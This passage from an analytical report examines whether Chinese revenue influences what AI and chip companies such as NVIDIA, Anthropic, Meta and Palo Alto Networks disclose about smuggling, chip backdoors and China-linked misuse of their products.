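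The grade measures more than how open a company is about hazards. Its ten indicators include whether a company signed voluntary commitments, answered the institute's survey and endorsed a public statement about superintelligence. Only one is specifically about reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. The evidence also predates OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, so the grades don't reflect how companies behaved in the incidents that tested them most.

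MiniMax earns a larger share of its revenue abroad than any other company discussed here, but the index doesn't cover it. Comparing MiniMax with Z.ai would be more useful than comparing either with Meta, because MiniMax and Z.ai are both young Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Z.ai sells mostly at home.

### NVIDIA's answers to Washington and Beijing

NVIDIA has faced conflicting demands to reassure the US government that its best chips aren't reaching China illegally and the Chinese government that the US can't track or disable the chips China buys. China provided about $17 billion of NVIDIA's revenue, or 13%, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That April, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, thought the Chinese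 market could be worth $50 billion, so future sales there mattered far more than current ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore charges three men with fraud over servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips |
| May 2025 | Huang says there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" |
| August 2025 | US prosecutors charge two Chinese nationals in California with illegally exporting NVIDIA chips |
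| December 2025 | The US Justice Department announces guilty pleas by a Houston company and its owner |

The Houston case covered at least $160 million of advanced chips that the company exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025, so smuggling was under way when Huang spoke. His claim of "no evidence" was too strong even then, because Singapore had already brought charges, though they were unproven.

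NVIDIA has a reasonable defence. Huang was talking about its newest systems, which weigh nearly two tons and are hard to hide, whereas the Houston case concerned older chips. Smugglers typically buy through resellers, and NVIDIA can't easily see what happens to a chip after several sales. The company has said it works with the authorities, and that building data centres from smuggled chips makes little sense because NVIDIA won't service them. None of the court cases shows that Huang knew about the shipments.

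He had a commercial reason to doubt the reports, because evidence of widespread smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls on sales to China and to countries such as Malaysia, through which smugglers might route chips. But a company that admitted knowing about diversion could also face penalties under US export law, and it would fear those even if it had no legal sales in China.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. US lawmakers had already proposed requiring chip companies to verify where their chips are. Within a week, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* in English and Chinese. He denied that NVIDIA's chips contained hidden controls and argued that adding any would give hackers a way in.

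NVIDIA might have been tempted to tell Washington privately that it could trace its chips and tell Beijing that it couldn't. Denying it publicly in English and Chinese makes that much harder, an effect that Farrell and Gibbons describe as discipline. The denial also suited NVIDIA commercially, because the company could reassure Chinese buyers while arguing against the American proposal. That doesn't make the denial false, and nobody seems to have published evidence of a hidden control in the H20.

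In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed that it had built software that can estimate which country a chip is in. Customers choose whether to install it, and NVIDIA said that it can't switch a chip off. The software is therefore consistent with Reber's article if "backdoor" means something hidden that lets an outsider take control. A Chinese buyer might still reasonably worry that an optional feature could become compulsory.

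The most serious open case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA said in 2025 that it had found no sign of Megaspeed diverting them. Singapore is still investigating the company's business, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*, and two US senators have asked the government to preserve related records. Megaspeed said it takes its duty to obey export law "extremely seriously", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

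Huang resigned in November 2026 amid reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of working for China and trying to influence NVIDIA's position on chip sales. No public investigation has established this, and China rejects it. NVIDIA's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets, and began an inquiry. Until that inquiry is complete, her influence is a possible explanation, alongside revenue, for what NVIDIA said about China.

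### Who names Chinese state-linked groups

If fear of losing Chinese sales keeps companies quiet, those that sell nothing in China should be more willing to report when Chinese state-linked groups misuse their products. Several companies have published such reports.

| Company | Business in China | Example of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms | November 2025: a state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 targets |
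| OpenAI | Doesn't offer ChatGPT there | February 2024: two China-linked hacking groups used its models |
| Microsoft | About 1.5% of revenue in 2024 | February 2024: published findings on the same two groups |
| Google | Sells advertising to Chinese exporters | January 2025: China-linked groups used Gemini |
| Meta | About 10% of revenue in 2023, from advertisers based there | August 2023: linked a network of fake accounts to Chinese law enforcement |

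Anthropic fits the prediction. Its prospectus repeats its account of the Claude Code attack, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists among the main risks. (Zhou points out that the attribution to China is Anthropic's own.) But leaving the Chinese market may not be why the company is outspoken. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that Chinese law can compel firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. A company that already distrusts the Chinese government will probably both refuse the sales and publish the accusations. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and a report of a Chinese attack helps the case for them.

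Meta is the clearest exception, since it named Chinese law enforcement while Chinese advertisers provided billions of dollars of its revenue. But those advertisers mostly want to reach customers abroad, so Beijing would hurt its own exporters by stopping them. Microsoft is another exception, though it has less to lose in China and sells security services, so a report naming foreign spies is good publicity. Some companies without an obvious stake in China also disclose little. Mistral, for instance, doesn't seem to publish regular reports of this kind, perhaps because it does less to look for misuse.

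Chinese developers can't help settle whether foreign revenue affects what AI companies publish about safety. If DeepSeek caught a Chinese intelligence agency misusing its model, it would have reasons to keep quiet that are unrelated to foreign sales. It also can't see how people use downloaded copies of its model.

There is no reliable link between selling in China and failing to name Chinese groups. A company may instead soften what it says, and an example comes from computer security. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, had decided not to name China in a report on a worldwide spying campaign. Two unnamed sources said that an earlier draft had linked the campaign to China, and that the company removed the link for fear that Beijing would retaliate against it or its customers. Chinese authorities had told firms to stop using its software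 the month before. Palo Alto denied that fear of retaliation was the reason. If the sources are right, the company left out only who was responsible, and still published the technical details that help people protect themselves.
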